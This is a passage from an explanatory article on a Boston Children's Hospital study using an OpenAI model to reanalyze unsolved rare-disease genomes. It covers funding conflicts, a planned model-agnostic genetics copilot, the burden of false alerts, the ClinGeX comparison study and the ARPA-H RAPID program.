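OpenAI wrote that the study gives patients, clinicians and customers no grounds for diagnosing disease with its models. It added that the study did not describe or endorse diagnosis as an intended customer use of ChatGPT or any other OpenAI product. OpenAI may have chosen this wording for legal reasons, because a product's intended use helps determine whether US regulators treat it as a medical device.

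Less than three weeks earlier, on 29 May 2026, OpenAI had published a promotional article about Boston Children's as a ChatGPT customer. OpenAI listed "40+ rare conditions diagnosed that had previously gone unresolved" as the first result, and also said that physicians at the hospital use AI for decision support. A hospital can use a model this way under close supervision without anyone recommending it to patients, but a parent who read only this article could easily conclude that ChatGPT diagnoses rare diseases.

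The figure of more than 40 can't be compared with the study's 18 because the article does not give the number of cases examined, the period covered or the standard of proof. Forty diagnoses would be a yield of 10% among 400 cases but 2% among 2,000. The article also describes the figure as conditions in one place and diagnoses in another, so two patients with the same disease could count as one or two.

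It is also unclear whether the 18 are among the 40. If they are, the hospital had made at least 22 other diagnoses with AI by late May, perhaps with different models or in patients outside the four study groups. Some of those diagnoses might not meet the study's four conditions. The notice about the research from Boston Children's Manton Center gives only the 18.

The May article's claim of 60,000 hours saved has even less to do with the study. Those savings came from more than 50 automations that support hospital operations, such as handling invoices. The article does not say that geneticists saved any of that time.

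### Who paid for the study

OpenAI built the model, helped support the research and employed several authors, including Jaech, the first author, and Shringarpure. Brownstein had a 2025 grant from the company's NextGenAI program. The paper also lists the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development as a funder.

OpenAI could gain a lot from a good result in a medical journal, but it would have had difficulty inflating the count of 18, because each diagnosis had to meet the study's four conditions. The authors had more freedom in choosing which cases to include, which solved cases to test and what to compare the model with. The study had no comparison group, and OpenAI's account omits how many candidates failed. Nothing suggests that the company suppressed anything, but a team with no stake in the product might have chosen differently.

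The hospital has its own interests because it is an OpenAI customer and receives research funding. According to The Harvard Crimson, researchers spend NextGenAI's computing credits on OpenAI's platform, which makes OpenAI's models cheaper for them to use than a competitor's.

The Manton Center will lead the next stage with a grant from the OpenAI Foundation. When Brownstein told the July panel that the grant came "from OpenAI", the moderator, who works for the company, asked her to confirm that it came from the Foundation and said that the two were separate. They are separate organizations, but the Foundation kept control of the company and a large stake in it when OpenAI restructured in 2025. The Foundation would therefore benefit financially if hospitals bought more of OpenAI's products.

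### The genetics copilot

The grant will help the center build a "platform-agnostic, low-cost genetics AI copilot", according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The copilot is meant to help clinical teams reanalyze rare-disease cases faster and more consistently. The grant is part of a $9.5 million round that also supports groups working on medical debt, drug repurposing and community health care. The Foundation has not published the center's share.

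The hospital already has a version for its own use. OpenAI's May article calls it a "co-pilot geneticist" and says it combines genetic data, patients' features and the medical literature. In July, Brownstein said that outside patients would still have to come to the Manton Center to benefit from the method, because other hospitals had no secure way to upload their data and run it. The new tool is supposed to solve that problem.

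"Platform-agnostic" means that the copilot should work with models from different companies. This would make the center less dependent on OpenAI, which withdrew o3 Deep Research from developers five weeks after the study appeared. A tool that depended on that model would already have stopped working. A hospital could also choose a model that its security rules allow, or run two models on the same case and compare their answers.

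But the team wrote its prompt by correcting o3's mistakes, and another model may make different ones. Each time a hospital changes models, it would need to test the copilot again on solved cases, preferably ones that nobody has published. OpenAI lists several other safeguards that future systems will need:

- **Versioned prompts** record the exact instructions behind each result, so that another team can repeat the analysis.
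- **Reference checks** confirm that a cited paper exists and supports the model's statement. In the invented seven-year-old's case, a good check would notice that the laboratory experiment involved a different variant.
- **Audit logs** record what the system did, which helps investigators trace an error.
- **Calibrated uncertainty** would let reviewers read the model's confidence scores as real probabilities.

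### Checking old cases automatically

Brownstein wants hospitals to rerun unsolved cases often and cheaply. Shringarpure described a system that would email the researcher when a relevant new paper came out. Beggs imagined AI agents reviewing stored data in the background and flagging anything new.

The girl in the earlier hypothetical case was sequenced in 2022, but nobody could explain her de novo variant until a 2024 paper described nine similar children. With automatic checks, the copilot could find that paper within days and send her variant to a geneticist with the evidence attached. Otherwise, she might not get an answer until an analyst happened to reopen her file.

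The computing would be manageable. At six to 10 minutes per case, one pass through 2,000 unsolved families would take 200 to 333 hours of model time, and a hospital could run many cases at once. The time people spend checking alerts would be a larger burden.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that monthly reruns find the correct answer for 40 of the 2,000 families over a year. If each rerun also produces a false alert for 1% of the families, reviewers will receive 240 false alerts that year, and only one alert in seven will be right. Busy reviewers might start to ignore the emails. Reducing the false alert rate to 0.1% would leave 24 false alerts, and more than 60% of all alerts would be right.

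Language models make this harder because their answers vary between runs. A new candidate gene in March may reflect an important paper published in February, or only chance variation in the model's output. The copilot could help by sending an alert only when it can cite evidence that did not exist at the last run, such as a new ClinVar entry. Conventional programs such as Talos already re-examine stored genomes automatically, so the copilot will also have to find diagnoses that those programs miss.

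### Hospitals without specialists

Brownstein said patients should not have to be at a major medical center to have every variant evaluated properly. Specialists are scarce even at those centers. She told Spichak that she spent six years of her PhD on one family and that the world does not have enough geneticists to investigate every case in depth.

However, she described the tool's users as clinicians and researchers who already know how to analyze a genome but lack the time. A small hospital may have nobody with that training. The copilot could give doctors there a short list of candidates, but they would struggle to notice a bad argument. OpenAI acknowledges that access to a model does not replace sequencing equipment, genetic counseling, confirmatory tests or specialist judgment. Small hospitals could run the copilot and send promising candidates to a larger center for review, though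 this would add to that center's work.

Viñas, whose experiments showed doctors trusting a misleading AI, told Spichak that researchers should test whether doctors make the same errors in real clinics. She also called for procedures that help people think critically about an AI's advice. These would matter most in a hospital where only one person checks the AI's output.

The copilot may also work better for some patients than for others. NSGC describes a study in which researchers translated descriptions of 40 genetic conditions into dozens of languages and asked language models to identify the conditions. Accuracy varied substantially with the language, translation method and model. HPO codes should avoid part of this problem because, unlike a clinician's notes, they are the same in every language.

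Reanalysis also can't help a child whose DNA nobody has sequenced. Beggs said that insurers have been slow to pay for genome sequencing. The Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario in Canada uses an algorithm called ThinkRare to find children who may need sequencing. It scans health records for signs of a rare disease and flags a few children for specialists to assess. Spichak reports that it has led to 21 new diagnoses, with a success rate of 70%. That rate is far higher than Boston's, but ThinkRare looks for children whom specialists have not yet assessed, while specialists had already failed to solve the Boston cases. Alexandre White-Brown, who manages the project, warned that records tend to be worse for patients who are not White or who live in rural areas. A program that searches records may therefore miss some of the children who already have the least access to specialists.

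### Later tests of similar tools

OpenAI says future studies should follow new cases at several hospitals and compare AI-assisted reanalysis with standard practice. They should measure the share of cases diagnosed, the time needed to find a candidate, clinicians' effort, false leads, cost and the effect on care. In late August 2026, Spichak reported that Boston Children's was looking to research many of these questions further.

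Newer models need their own tests too. OpenAI presents GPT-Rosalind, a model built for the life sciences, as better suited to questions such as how a variant changes a protein's structure. That could help with missense variants, which are often hard to classify. But the Boston study did not test GPT-Rosalind, so its results don't show how many unsolved cases the newer model could solve.

A test of a different system suggests that specialized tools can help a lot. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ClinGeX, which gives a language model 105 small, expert-reviewed "skills". A skill might look up a variant in a database or apply a professional guideline. The system selects the skills it needs for each question. The main test used the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4, but the researchers also tried other models. The Manton Center's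 copilot is also supposed to work with different models.

The researchers asked ClinGeX and several other systems to classify 79 small variants from ClinVar. ClinGeX matched the experts' classification 89.9% of the time, compared with 49.4% for OpenAI's Deep Research, the best of the others. The Boston task was different, because the model had to find a suspicious variant among thousands and people classified the variants. The scoring was also strict. In one example, Deep Research's answer of "pathogenic" was marked wrong because the correct answer was "likely pathogenic", although either classification would have been enough for a diagnosis in the Boston study.

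Zheng and colleagues also tested whether ClinGeX helped professionals. Forty-five of them, with three to 10 years of experience, each worked on nine real cases: three without AI, three with the ordinary DeepSeek chatbot and three with ClinGeX. A panel of experts then judged their conclusions.

| Task | Correct without AI | Correct with DeepSeek | Correct with ClinGeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing a variant by the ACMG/AMP criteria | 10 of 45 | 7 of 45 | 23 of 45 |
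| Interpreting a rare-disease case | 13 of 45 | 14 of 45 | 26 of 45 |
| Making a decision about cancer treatment | 14 of 45 | 9 of 45 | 29 of 45 |

The general chatbot gave little or no help, while ClinGeX roughly doubled the number of correct answers and cut the median time for the first task from 60 minutes to 15. Professionals using ClinGeX still got 19 of the 45 rare-disease cases wrong. Human review of the AI's work is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, unless the reviewer is very skilled or someone else checks the conclusion. The Boston study required both a second reviewer and a consensus.

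In a one-month trial, 11 professionals used ClinGeX in their ordinary work and adopted its conclusions fully or partly in 94.8% of 96 tasks. They chose which tasks to report, and their adopting a conclusion doesn't show that it was correct. ClinGeX's developers ran all of these tests, so independent researchers still need to check the results. None of the tests measured how many previously unsolved patients the system could diagnose.

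A US government program could provide more independent comparisons. ARPA-H will spend up to $98.5 million over four and a half years on Rare Disease AI/ML for Precision Integrated Diagnostics, or RAPID. A team led by the University of North Carolina will link patients' long-term medical records with genetic data and information patients provide. Another, led by the nonprofit Sage Bionetworks, will build a secure platform where researchers can test AI tools against common standards. The program will also hold public competitions where outside teams can use RAPID's data and benchmarks.

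Such a platform could compare the Manton Center's copilot with Exomiser, Talos and ClinGeX on the same patients. To be useful for reanalysis, the tests would need to include unsolved cases and follow them long enough to see which candidates experts confirm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Google have promised RAPID computing credits, expertise or engineering help. This will make large tests cheaper, but ARPA-H will need to keep companies from influencing the evaluation of their own models.

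RAPID is also preparing for the patients Finlayson and Rehm have in mind. Two companies, FDNA and Probably Genetic, will develop AI tools people can use directly, with information such as photos, videos and voice recordings. Probably Genetic's tools are meant to connect users with confirmatory testing. Patients who use an ordinary chatbot have to arrange that testing themselves.
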